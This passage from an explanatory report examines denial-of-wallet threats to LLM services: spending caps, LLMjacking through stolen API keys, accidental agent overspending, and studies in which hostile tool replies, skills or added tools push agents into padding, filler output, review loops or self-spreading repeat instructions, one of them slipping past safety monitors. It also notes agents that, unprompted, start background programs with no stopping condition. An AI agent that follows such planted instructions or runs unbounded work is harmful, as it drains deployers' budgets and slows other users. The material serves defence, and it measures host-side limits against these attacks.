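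| Spending cap | Bill after a one-day attack | Time without service | Bill after a month-long attack | Time without service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,610 | None | $91,900 | None |
| $3,000 a month | $3,000 | 29 days | $3,000 | 29 days |
| $100 a day | $1,650 | 23 hours | $3,000 | 29 days |

Without a cap, the attack only costs the shop money. The monthly cap prevents most of that loss in the month-long attack, but it lets fewer than 2,500 requests shut down the chatbot until the next month. A saboteur who wants the chatbot offline can therefore stop after one day. The daily cap limits the harm from a short attack much better, but it allows less than double the normal spending, so a busy sale day might also trigger it.

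Whether to have a spending cap depends on what the service is worth. In this example, each day of service under attack costs $3,063, so the shop should keep paying only if a day of the chatbot is worth more than that. The software developer Simon Willison, who has been wary of putting LLM applications online for fear of large bills, wants them to stop working as soon as they reach a chosen dollar limit (Willison, 2026). A company whose customers depend on an assistant in emergencies might reasonably choose to keep it running and pay the bill.

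### Caps, prepaid credit and alerts in late 2026

In February 2026, a three-person startup in Mexico received an $82,314 bill for Google's Gemini models after someone used its stolen API key for 48 hours. Until Google added spending caps, customers could only monitor their spending or set alerts, which did not stop it, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*.

Customers can now set a monthly spending cap for each project. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google blocks the service when a project reaches its cap and emails the project's owners instructions for lifting the block. Unless the owners lift it, the block ends when the next budget period starts, usually on the first of the month.

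Since April 2026, Google has also capped monthly spending across each customer's whole billing account, with limits starting at $250 for the lowest paid tier. With a $250 limit, the Mexican startup would have lost far less money, but it would have lost access to Gemini for the rest of the month. Google's notice advised customers to plan ahead to "prevent service disruption". A customer named Donald complained about this on Google's developer forum and asked why Google couldn't simply charge customers and let them pay.

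The account maximum rises automatically as a customer moves to higher tiers, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that customers move up as soon as they meet the criteria. These include cumulative spending, so a slow attack on a customer who keeps paying could help to raise the limit. A project cap that the customer sets does not rise automatically.

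Prepaid credit works much like a cap, because the customer can't lose more than the balance. Google requires new paying customers to prepay and may allow those at its third tier to pay afterwards. The minimum prepayment was $10 in June 2026, according to a copy of the billing page at Tech Dev Notes (2026). At the prices in the chatbot example, eight of the long requests would use up nearly all of that. If the customer turns on automatic top-ups, the service keeps running, but losses are no longer limited to the balance.

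OpenAI removed its hard API caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22, according to Torii, a company that sells tools for managing software subscriptions. Torii adds that Amazon can cap a single run on Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies, while Google's caps cover a billing period. A cap on one run stops a runaway agent sooner but doesn't limit the total cost of many small runs. Each provider sees only its own charges, so a deployer that uses three providers could lose the sum of three caps.

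Spending can exceed a cap if the software checks it too late. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested several controls on a program stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of about half a cent. Controls that counted steps instead of dollars let spending reach about 14 times the cap. Tools that counted dollars checked the total after each answer, so they let one request go over the limit before they refused the next. An attacker can increase the overspending by sending requests at the same time. A hundred of the chatbot's long requests, all admitted before any finishes, would add about $120.

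A cap may also deny service by triggering when it shouldn't. In the forum post *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer reported losing service for more than 15 hours, although the billing page showed spending of ¥9,089. If the account is accurate, the cap cut off service at less than half the limit the customer had set.

Financial loss and an outage can also occur together. In June 2026, the developer of a small app that normally cost about $3 a month reported in a forum post titled *Urgent* that the app had run up a bill of $4,897 in 20 days, mostly from about 1.65 million Gemini requests. The project had also been suspended, so the app no longer worked.

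### Who bears the cost

Denial of wallet works only against someone whose bill rises with use. Depending on how the service charges, that may be the provider, the deployer or nobody.

| Arrangement | Who pays for extra tokens | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| API with per-token billing | Deployer | A cap, a prepaid balance or the deployer's funds |
| Flat subscription to a provider's chatbot | Provider | Usage limits on each account |
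| Free tier or free trial | The company that offers it | Usage limits, if attackers can't open many accounts |
| Deployer's own hardware | Nobody, apart from some electricity | The capacity of the machines |
| Rented machines that scale automatically | Deployer, by the hour | A maximum number of machines |

A business is most exposed when it pays a provider per token but charges its own users a flat fee. At the chatbot's costs, a subscriber who pays $20 a month becomes unprofitable after 17 long requests in that month.

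Usage limits on free accounts are less effective when it is easy to open another account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes people who use large numbers of bots to register fake accounts and pool the free credit. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000, so a fraudulent application that succeeds can be worth much more than an ordinary free trial. No victim receives a bill, but the company that grants the credit bears the cost.

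When a deployer runs the model on its own hardware, the attack is an ordinary denial of service, unless the deployer rents more machines to shorten the wait and is billed for them.

People who connect a coding assistant to their own API account pay for each token, as deployers do. A puzzle hidden in a code repository would therefore raise their bills.

### How token billing differs from serverless billing

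Kelly and colleagues estimated that 1,000 hijacked machines sending photographs to a thumbnail function would cause a loss of $40,000 a month. The next table shows how many requests to the shop's chatbot would cost the same amount.

| Request | Cost of each | Requests for $40,000 | Average time between requests over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail of an iPhone photograph | $0.000028 | 1.44 billion | 0.0018 seconds |
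| Chatbot answer of 300 tokens | $0.016 | 2.5 million | 1 second |
| Chatbot answer of 30,000 tokens | $1.204 | 33,200 | 78 seconds |

Billing by the token makes a costly attack easier to hide. A lone attacker on a serverless function can hardly run up a large bill without being conspicuous. On an LLM service, an attacker who can get 30,000 tokens out of each request can cause the full loss with less than one request a minute. The attacker could also spread these requests over 50 accounts, so that each sends only about 22 a day.

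The cost of a serverless request can vary widely too. A function that runs until a five-minute limit costs 1,250 times as much as the fastest thumbnail in Kelly and colleagues' tests. That is still only about a third of a cent, compared with $5.12 for 128,000 output tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. The running time of a thumbnail function also depends mainly on the size of the image, so the developer can test different sizes in advance and check each image's size before accepting the upload. An LLM can give answers of very different lengths to the same question.

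A payer can therefore calculate the input charge beforehand but has only an upper limit for the rest:

greatest possible cost = input tokens × input price + output cap × output price

If the chatbot's output cap is 128,000 tokens, a question that usually costs 1.6 cents could cost about $5.12. To be certain of staying within its budget, a deployer would have to set aside that amount, 320 times the usual cost, for each request until the answer was complete. With $3,000 left, it could admit only 585 requests at a time. A cap of 1,000 tokens would reduce the reserve to 4.4 cents per request but would cut off some legitimate answers.

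Khan built software that reserves money in this way. In its default setting, it typically set aside four to six times the actual cost, and it never exceeded its limit in the live tests. Khan excludes reasoning models from this guarantee because providers may bill for hidden tokens that the output cap does not cover. According to OpenAI's guide, however, the cap for its models does include reasoning tokens. The exclusion may still apply to other providers, so a deployer needs to check how each one defines its output limit.

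### Whether cheaper tokens shrink the harm

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the shop switched each year to the cheapest model as capable as its current one, the same month of usage that cost $120,400 would cost about $9,300 one year later.

Many deployers spend the savings on a better model, and the best models have not become cheaper per token. In May 2024, Anthropic's Claude 2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens through Amazon. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same for input but $40 for output, two-thirds more.

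Requests have also grown longer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, in which the average length rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025.

A lower price also leaves the proportions unchanged. If every price fell by a factor of 13, the 1,000 long requests would still raise the shop's bill by 75%. If the shop cut its monthly cap in the same proportion, it would still lose service after about 2,450 hostile requests. Cheaper tokens therefore help a deployer that keeps its old budget and model, because S stays the same while L and A fall, but they help much less if the deployer spends what it saves.

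### LLMjacking

LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's model access through stolen keys or accounts. The thief wants the model's output, or the money others will pay for it, and the victim's bill is a by-product.

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig reported an attack in which thieves obtained cloud credentials from a system running outdated web software. As Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, explains, their tools tested credentials against ten AI services without running any real prompts. The thieves also appeared to use a program that gives customers access to models while hiding the keys, which suggests that they meant to sell the access. Brucato estimated the greatest possible cost to a victim from the quota and prices for Claude 2:

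500 thousand tokens a minute × $0.016 per thousand × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The price in this formula is halfway between the input and output prices. If the thief used the quota only for output, the cost would be $69,120. The estimate assumes that a thief uses the whole quota in four regions all day, and nobody in this case had received such a bill. In September 2024 Sysdig raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus.

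By 2026, victims were receiving bills of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, presents Google's findings on thefts across several providers. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report as saying that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second.

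In another incident, a resale service shifted almost $1 million in costs to one company while offering customers unlimited access for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) names a service, Jet Night, with an unlimited plan at that price, and reports that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. A reseller using stolen keys can profit from a handful of subscriptions, whereas one that paid for its tokens would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover $1 million.

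Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes cases with nearly a million dollars in charges. Thieves fed accidentally exposed credentials into a resale service within minutes. These cases support Google's account of the scale, although the two companies may have investigated some of the same incidents.

Several of the victims Google describes had never used LLM services before the thieves switched them on, so they had no reason to set a token budget. Sugue also reports that one thief kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's system while watching the victim's bill on the billing page. Google describes this as a way to avoid controls, and watching the bill could also help a thief judge how soon the owner might notice. Out of context, the same behaviour looks like an attempt to run up a large bill.

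The difference in aims is clearest when the victim reaches a spending cap. A thief loses the stolen access and has to find another key, while an attacker who wants to harm the victim has used up the month's budget and taken the service offline. If the provider cancels the bill, the thief still keeps the output, but an attacker who only wanted to inflict a financial loss has failed.

Theft can also cause a denial of service that the thief did not intend. Brucato notes that thieves who use up a model's quota can block the organisation's own requests. This counts as denial of service under Yu and Gligor's definition, although anyone who defines an attack by its purpose would call it theft.

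Outsiders can get free computation without stealing a key. The CIO.com article *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) describes how they trick companies' customer-service chatbots into doing unrelated work. The company pays for each answer, but the freeloader wants the answer and is probably happy for the chatbot to stay online.

### Overspending without an attacker

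To find cases in which agents overspent by accident, Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 reports found from 2023 to 2026. Of those 110 reports, 63 were confirmed incidents. The rest were mostly requests for a spending limit or maintainers' statements that their project lacked one.

The largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, concerned retry loops, in which software keeps repeating a failed request and each attempt adds to the bill. Another 22 involved costs that the software did not show correctly, and 13 involved a growing history that made each request longer. In one of the most extreme cases, a component that only monitored an agent consumed up to two million tokens in a single call. At GPT-6.2 Astra's input price, two million tokens would cost about $16.

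Eleven entries concerned agents that divide work among several others. Suppose $10 remains and two agents each want to spend $8. If both check the balance before either records its spending, both may proceed and spend $16 in total. When Khan reproduced this error, the software exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. It stayed within budget in all 30 runs when each agent had to finish its check and record its spending before the next could start.

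The losses are far smaller than in the LLMjacking cases. The largest was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which developers prevented a type of overrun before at least one user had paid for it, but a catalogue based on users' complaints is unlikely to include such a case.

The catalogue shows that independent projects keep having this problem, but not how common it is, because Khan deliberately searched for failures. It also omits private systems, whose losses may be much larger. The count of 63 is less certain than it seems. A second person checked the entries and agreed closely with the first, but on a different set of categories from the one that produces the count. The two agreed only moderately on what had caused each overrun.

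An accident and an attack can look the same on a bill. A set of security controls from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, uses one alert for unusual spending, whether the cause is denial of wallet or a runaway agent. That makes sense when the immediate task is to stop the spending, but the alert can't show whether anyone caused it deliberately.

### Evidence of attacks meant only to run up a bill

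The best direct evidence comes from one practitioner, Matt Lenhard, who investigated services that resell access to American models, mostly in China, for *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (2026). Lenhard also reports tracking a new form of abuse in which attackers send floods of simultaneous requests "purely to burn a provider's spend". Unlike the resellers, these attackers have no financial motive. The report is credible, but Lenhard doesn't name a victim, give a loss or say how many such floods there have been.

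The forum post about the $4,897 bill shows how little a victim may be able to tell about the cause. The 1.65 million requests cost about a third of a cent each. Someone trying to maximise the bill could have asked for much longer answers, but many cheap requests would fit a clumsy attacker, a reseller or a software fault equally well.

To establish motive, an investigator would need to see the prompts and know whether anyone used the answers. Resale traffic should contain many different people's questions, while an attacker who only wants to run up the bill might send the same useless request thousands of times. These records often don't exist. Brucato found that Amazon's standard activity log did not include prompts or answers, and that the resale software avoided accounts whose owners had turned on fuller logging.

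Attackers might use a stolen key purely to cause damage, even though they could sell it, because its resale price is small compared with the damage it can do. One package in Lenhard's article offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60. The article gives the ratio as $0.13 to the dollar, but that is the price in yuan, and in dollars it is less than two cents. At this price, $100,000 of stolen usage would sell for about $1,800. A competitor or a former employee might willingly give that up to inflict the larger loss, and someone who attacks a free chatbot has no resale income to give up.

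Zhang and colleagues showed in the laboratory that a compromised tool can raise an agent's bill, but they state that they did not estimate how common such attacks are or examine what would motivate them.

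## How hostile tool output raises an agent's costs

An agent works through a task in a loop. The host application, which runs the agent, sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools. When the model outputs a tool request, the host runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of another request. Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets third parties offer tools on their own servers.

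The model retains nothing between calls, so the host must resend the earlier messages and tool results with each one. Some providers store the conversation for the host, but they still bill the stored text as input to every new call. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues use the title phrase for tool output that stays in the history and adds to the bill on each later call.

### Why an agent pays for the same result many times

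Let P be the number of tokens in the initial prompt and T the average number in a tool result. The first call sends P tokens, the second sends P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1) × T. Adding these up gives

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. It has the same form as the number of comparisons that colliding keys cause in a hash table. The next table shows example costs for an initial prompt and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, at GPT-6.2 Astra's input prices. These costs exclude the model's own messages, which also stay in the history.

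| Calls | New tokens | Resent tokens | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 55,000 | $0.44 | $0.12 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 190,000 | 210,000 | $1.68 | $0.28 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,950,000 | 5,050,000 | $40.40 | $2.98 |

Doubling the calls from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the input, because each call resends the earlier tool results. In the 20-call session, the deployer pays for the first tool result 19 times and for the last one once. Caching cuts the price of resent text to a twentieth of the normal rate, which saves a lot in short sessions. But the amount of resent text still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, and after about 50 calls it costs more than the new text even at the lower price.

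Tool calls can also raise an agent's costs without an attacker. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that failed calls could cause runaway growth in the model's input, because the software added the history and standing instructions again after each failure. It recommends a program that detects such loops and restarts the task.

An attacker can make the tool results longer or cause the agent to make more calls. If each result had 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the 20-call session would use 1.92 million input tokens and cost $15.36 without caching.

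### An attacker who controls only a tool's replies

Zhang and colleagues assume that the deployer has already connected the agent to an outside tool, such as a document search, and that the attacker controls the tool's output. The attacker can't change the user's task, the tool's name or description, the host's settings or the budget, and has no access to the deployer's account. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't prevent the attack, because this tool is already on the list.

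In a small test of this mechanism with GPT-5.5, the agent had to search a three-page document, and the tool returned the correct facts with 400 tokens of padding. When only the first reply contained padding, each of the three later calls was about 405 tokens longer than in an ordinary session. When every reply contained it, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens, as the formula predicts. Removing the padding before the next call brought the final input back to within eight tokens of normal. The agent found the required information in all eight sessions, so a user who looked only at the answer would not have noticed the padding. Two sessions had unexplained jumps in their token counts, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the comparison.

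The main study comprised 243 runs, with and without attacks, on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral. It tested six types of attack. Most of the hostile tool replies combined costly content with a reason to call a tool again, such as a notice that more results were available. The next table includes 13 further runs on other models but covers only the 78 sessions for which a list price was available.

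| Attack | What the hostile tool does | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Returns padding and asks for another call | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Polymorphic | Changes the format and length of the padding each time | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Cross-tool | Sends the agent back and forth between several tools | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Stealth | Starts with small replies and enlarges them later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
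| Output-heavy | Asks the model for long analyses and summaries | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Scheduled | Lengthens its replies round by round and reports that it needs more pages | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| None | Returns ordinary results | 9 | $0.01 | $0.025 |

The most expensive attack session cost about 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary one. This comparison is limited because there were only nine ordinary sessions, the user's task in them was different, and the prices leave out cache discounts. The cross-tool attack also changed the tools' descriptions, so it required control of more than their replies.

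A fairer test compared hostile and ordinary tools on the same four-step tasks at two providers and counted cache discounts. The direct attack raised costs by 25% at one provider and 31% at the other, and the scheduled attack raised them by 19% and 24%. The stealth attack left costs unchanged at one provider and lowered them by 12% at the other. Hostile tools add most of their cost in long sessions, and four steps presumably gave the stealth attack's replies little time to grow.

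How long a session lasts depends partly on the model. All nine direct attacks on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two rounds, while the stealth attack kept it running longer and used much more input. Across models and attacks, average input growth closely tracked the number of rounds. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the recorded sessions after two to four rounds, the gap between the more and less vulnerable model families shrank from a factor of about 4 to 1.5. A model that stops early costs less to run under attack but is also less useful for long tasks.

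### What the factor of 14,293 measures

The most striking number in *Persistent Billable State* is an amplification factor of 14,293, from a direct attack on Mistral-Large. The factor is

total input over all calls / input of the first call

This measure doesn't compare an attack with an ordinary session. The harmless 20-call session in the earlier example has a factor of 210 only because it resends its history.

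The result also depends heavily on the length of the first call. If that call had 100 tokens, a factor of 14,293 would mean about 1.43 million tokens in total. If the host had instead begun a 20-call session with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, the attacker's text would add just as many tokens, but the factor would be about 163. Real agents often start with long instructions. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) found that ordinary requests to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, used between 13,337 and 60,593 input tokens in total, depending on the model.

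In Zhang and colleagues' data, ordinary sessions had median factors between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families, and one session reached 209. In the sixth, Qwen, the model made only one call in every ordinary session, so the factor was always exactly 1 and any attack that led to a second call would look worse. On Llama, the median for the direct attack was 39.8, slightly below the 42.3 for ordinary sessions. The scheduled attack had higher factors than ordinary sessions in all six families, by more than chance would explain, but the tasks again differed.

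On Mistral-Large, the direct attack's median was 4,337, which is 183 times the ordinary median of 23.7. That is still a large effect, and a more informative figure than 14,293.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

The obvious remedy is to stop resending old tool results, but an agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of handling them on 12 tasks at two providers:

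- Keep sends every earlier result in full.
- Delete replaces earlier results with a short note of where they came from.
- Compress replaces them with a brief summary of facts, which an ordinary program writes without another model call.

In task versions where each new result repeated the important facts, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing it, even with cache discounts. In versions where each result contained a fact the agent needed later, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks at each provider with deletion. It completed 10 at one provider and 11 at the other with compression, and at least 10 at each with the full history.

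Compression therefore saved nearly as much as deletion without losing the needed facts. But the tasks suited compression because they involved operations such as adding numbers or sorting a list over three steps, so a program could easily pick out what mattered. Summarising a web page or a long piece of software is much harder without knowing which detail the agent will need ten steps later. Having a model write the summary uses more tokens and creates another opportunity for the hostile text to influence a model.

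### Four limits in the host application

A shorter history doesn't limit the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore add four checks that the host makes before it sends anything back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions. The moderate settings were:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 50,000 tokens per session and 20,000 per call |
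| Growth between calls | 10,000 extra tokens, or more than three times the first call's input if the increase also exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Use of tools | 5 rounds in a row, 3 tool calls per round and 15 in total |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed against all three versions, and the growth check usually acted first. In live tests, the host stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and the provider rejected the other two because the messages were too large. The growth check interrupted 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions.

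A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, did almost as well. It stopped all six types of attack in the replay and interrupted no ordinary sessions, but only after 26% of the attack's cost had built up, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth check.

These results depend on the sessions being short. In another test, with 60 longer tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps each, the limit on consecutive tool use interrupted every task at the sixth round. Zhang and colleagues then changed this limit so that it applied only when the history was also growing suspiciously. The revised limit interrupted none of the tasks, but the $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven. The token limits could also interrupt ordinary tasks. If the 50,000-token limit is a total for the session, it would have stopped an ordinary OpenClaw request on two of Dong and Lu's three models.

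A host can accommodate long tasks by raising the spending limit as the agent makes progress. In a test of 24 tasks with ten milestones each, a fixed $0.10 limit allowed 13 tasks to succeed and interrupted nine, all of them after the ninth milestone. A second policy allowed $0.13 once the host had confirmed seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. Under this policy, 22 tasks succeeded and the limit interrupted none. But the second policy also allowed more spending, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of the extra money from the effect of releasing it in stages. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have worked just as well. The host must also be able to check progress itself, since a hostile tool could falsely report progress. Such checks are practical for ten numbered steps but much less so for open-ended research.

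An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them. Zhang and colleagues built seven such sessions, and the most expensive cost $0.105 before the host stopped it. The controls apply to each session separately, so 1,000 attacked sessions a day could still cost a deployer about $100.

### Tools that demand long calls

Padding a tool's output mainly raises the cost of input tokens. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) increases the number of output tokens, which cost more each. A hostile server requires the agent to call its tool several times and write a long piece of filler text in each call, and it returns the real result only after the last call. The output cap applies to each call separately, so a session with six calls can produce six times as much text as a single answer.

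An experiment compared the malicious server with a normal one on 464 queries and six models. Average output rose most on Mistral Large, from 87 to 57,255 tokens, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase among the models was 65-fold. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, the Mistral Large increase would raise the output charge from about a third of a cent to $2.29 per query. An automatic search improved the attack's wording, but a handwritten version had already raised Mistral Large's average output on the same queries to 37,937 tokens, 436 times its output with the normal server.

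The attack lengthened the session and still left a correct final answer in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the test set. Monitoring programs that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged it less than 3% of the time, because filling in a tool's required fields looks like a normal part of the task. *OTora*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a related attack that increases an agent's reasoning or tool use. Because both attacks can leave the final answer correct, checking answers alone can't prevent the extra spending.

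The attack also slowed other users' requests. With 25 queries running at once on eight GPUs, it raised peak KV cache use from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and roughly halved the speed of legitimate requests on the same machine. The cache never filled, so the delay probably came from processing many long requests in each pass rather than from evictions. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the total cost, but Zhou and colleagues found that the attack usually still worked and used most of what the cap allowed.

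They ran all of these tests in a simulator where each task needed only one tool. Dong and Lu tried the same idea on a working copy of OpenClaw. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. Dong and Lu's hostile skill presented the filler as a verification step. The next table compares ordinary requests with the skill's most demanding setting, which called for five sequences of 2,000 items each.

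| Model | Cost, ordinary and attacked | Increase in input | Output tokens, ordinary and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019, $0.286 | 16.4 times | 267, 1,273 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008, $0.023 | 2.9 times | 719, 3,667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187, $1.011 | 5.1 times | 343, 5,333 |

Writing out all the sequences would have taken at least 10,000 tokens. The models used far fewer because they soon wrote short scripts to produce the filler, which mostly defeated the attempt to inflate output. The bill still rose because each extra step resent OpenClaw's long instructions and growing history. On Gemini, about 91% of the input came from the cache, so the real bill would be lower than the list-price figure in the table. Claude failed to return the expected result at this setting, which a user would notice.

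The 16.4-fold increase is also uncertain. Dong and Lu describe another Gemini run at the same setting in which tokens rose 8.9-fold. Across all settings, input rose 2.7-fold to 16.4-fold, far below the increases of hundreds of times that the simulator produced for output.

### Tools that send an agent in circles

A tool that returns little text can still raise an agent's costs by prompting it to take more steps. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds 14 simple tools to the agent's list. Some prompt the agent to repeat a check, and others appear to be stages of a review whose last stage leads back to the first. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the sequence can continue indefinitely.

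The coding agent Qwen-Code attempted seven programming problems, first with 44 ordinary tools and then with the 14 hostile ones added. Average token use on the model MiniMax-M2 rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million, a factor of 142.4. On GLM-4.6 it rose from 334,300 to 33.8 million tokens, which would cost about $270 at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price without caching. The smallest increase among the five models was 5.5-fold. Some runs hit the limit on computation and produced no answer.

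In a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, the same 14 tools raised token use by at most 14.6 times. The attack was hard to notice on science questions because the answers stayed about as accurate as before. It was obvious on a set of programming problems, where three models' accuracy fell below 10%.

Lee and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning by suppressing the words they use when they start to reconsider an answer. This didn't prevent the loops, because it shortens each step without reducing the number of steps. Limits on tool use address the problem more directly, but the limits in these tests were very loose, allowing up to 1,000 rounds per session. The tests also favored the attacker, because hostile tools made up nearly a quarter of the coding agent's list.

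### Why the ratios can't be ranked

These studies report maximum factors of 14,293, 658, 142 and 16, but each number answers a different question.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the factor counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Replies of a configured tool | Input tokens | The first call of the same session |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server's text and replies | Output tokens | The same query with an honest server |
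| Lee and colleagues | 14 added tools | Input and output tokens | The same problem without those tools |
| Dong and Lu | An installed skill | Input tokens | An ordinary request to the same model |

The factor by which token use increases depends heavily on the baseline. The session with 20 calls and 210,000 input tokens has a factor of 210 compared with its own first call. If a benign tool would have let the agent finish in two calls and 3,000 tokens, the factor is 70. If the agent would still have needed 20 calls with a benign tool, but with results of 100 tokens each, it would have used 39,000 tokens, and the factor is 5.4.

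The measured increase also depends on the unit. In the same Gemini test by Dong and Lu, input rose 16.4-fold, cost 14.8-fold and output 4.8-fold. Deployers estimating a possible loss should use dollars per session, after cache discounts, for an agent similar to their own.

### Filling an agent's memory and disk

An agent can also keep data that it never sends back to the model. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues studied 20 open-source agents that anyone with access can prompt. Here the attacker is a user, and the scarce resources are the memory and disk of the machine running the agent.

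They distinguish three periods for which agents keep data, because each calls for a different attack:

- Some data lasts for one request, so a single prompt must exhaust the machine, for example by making the agent load an enormous file.
- Some lasts until the chat session ends, so the attacker can build it up over many messages.
- Some stays after the session ends, so the attacker can keep starting new sessions.

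In one agent, a 30-second time limit kept each download to about 300 megabytes, and another rule limited the number of messages per session. But the agent never deleted the files, so about 33 downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk.

Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a testing program that finds where an agent stores data, then writes and refines prompts to fill that storage. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, and 15 of the flaws have received public vulnerability numbers. Most of the agents ran with the minimum memory and disk their makers recommended, so larger machines would take longer to fail.

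One of these flaws is almost the reverse of persistent billable state, because the agent kept every tool result in its machine's memory but by default sent none of the earlier ones to the model. Reaching the model's input limit would have ended the session, but the stored history didn't count toward that limit, so it could grow until the machine ran out of memory. The size of each call would have looked normal on the deployer's token bill.

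### Instructions that spread between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to spread an instruction that makes an agent repeat a useless response and pass the same instruction to its neighbours. The paper counts an agent as blocked when it keeps giving that response.

With ten GPT-4o mini agents that could all see each other's messages, CORBA blocked 79% of the agents on one software platform and 92% on another. An older method, which told agents to repeat an action 100 times and ask others to do the same, blocked 52% and 64%. CORBA's advantage was less consistent on other models. With five GPT-3.5 agents on the first platform, it blocked 22%, while the older method blocked 74%. CORBA did better when each agent could contact only some of the others, blocking 57% to 98% of agents within about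 four to eight rounds.

These figures measure lost availability. CORBA's tests didn't record token use or spending, so they don't show how much such an attack would cost. The tests also used models that were already old by 2026. The cost should grow with the number of blocked agents, and faster if each agent keeps the others' messages in its history.

Agents can fall into similar loops by accident. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, Discord and files got stuck in conversations that consumed resources, and they answered harmless requests by starting background programs with no stopping condition. In a survey of resource-consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have barely examined the costs of agents' long-term memory. A hostile tool result stored in that memory could in principle raise the bill in later sessions too, even if each session had its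 own limit.

### Who should set the limit

Before publishing *Persistent Billable State*, its researchers reported the problem to Mistral and Groq, to two makers of agent-building software, and to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit. The MCP maintainers closed the report, replying that their toolkit doesn't send tool results back to the model and that the host application is responsible for limiting how results return to the model. The other reports were still under review when the paper appeared.

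The maintainers are right that the host should decide on limits, because it has the task, the results and the budget, and it controls whether to make another call. A hostile tool server won't limit itself, and the provider sees the tokens but can't easily tell whether the agent still needs an old result.

Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP repositories for tool servers and the software that connects them. Only 17 had any working limit on input size, request rate, repeated calls or cost. One limited cost, and none had all four kinds. The audit shows that deployers can't rely on tool servers for protection, but it gives little evidence of how many hosts have limits of their own. It also couldn't detect limits that operators set outside the code.

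Rate limits are still useful on honest tool servers. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes attacks that make an agent send excessive or very resource-intensive tool calls, which can slow the tool server and other agents that share it. A server's rate limit protects that server and its other users, but not a deployer whose agent's history fills up with padding from elsewhere.

Leaving cost control to the host also means relying on many separate developers, some of whom will never think about it. Makers of agent-building software could help by turning on a spending limit by default, but no single limit suits every task. Ten cents is plenty for a document search and far too little for a day-long programming task. The deployer has to decide how much a task is worth, and can set a spending cap with the provider to cover sessions that the host fails to stop.

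## Which web and cloud defences work for LLM services

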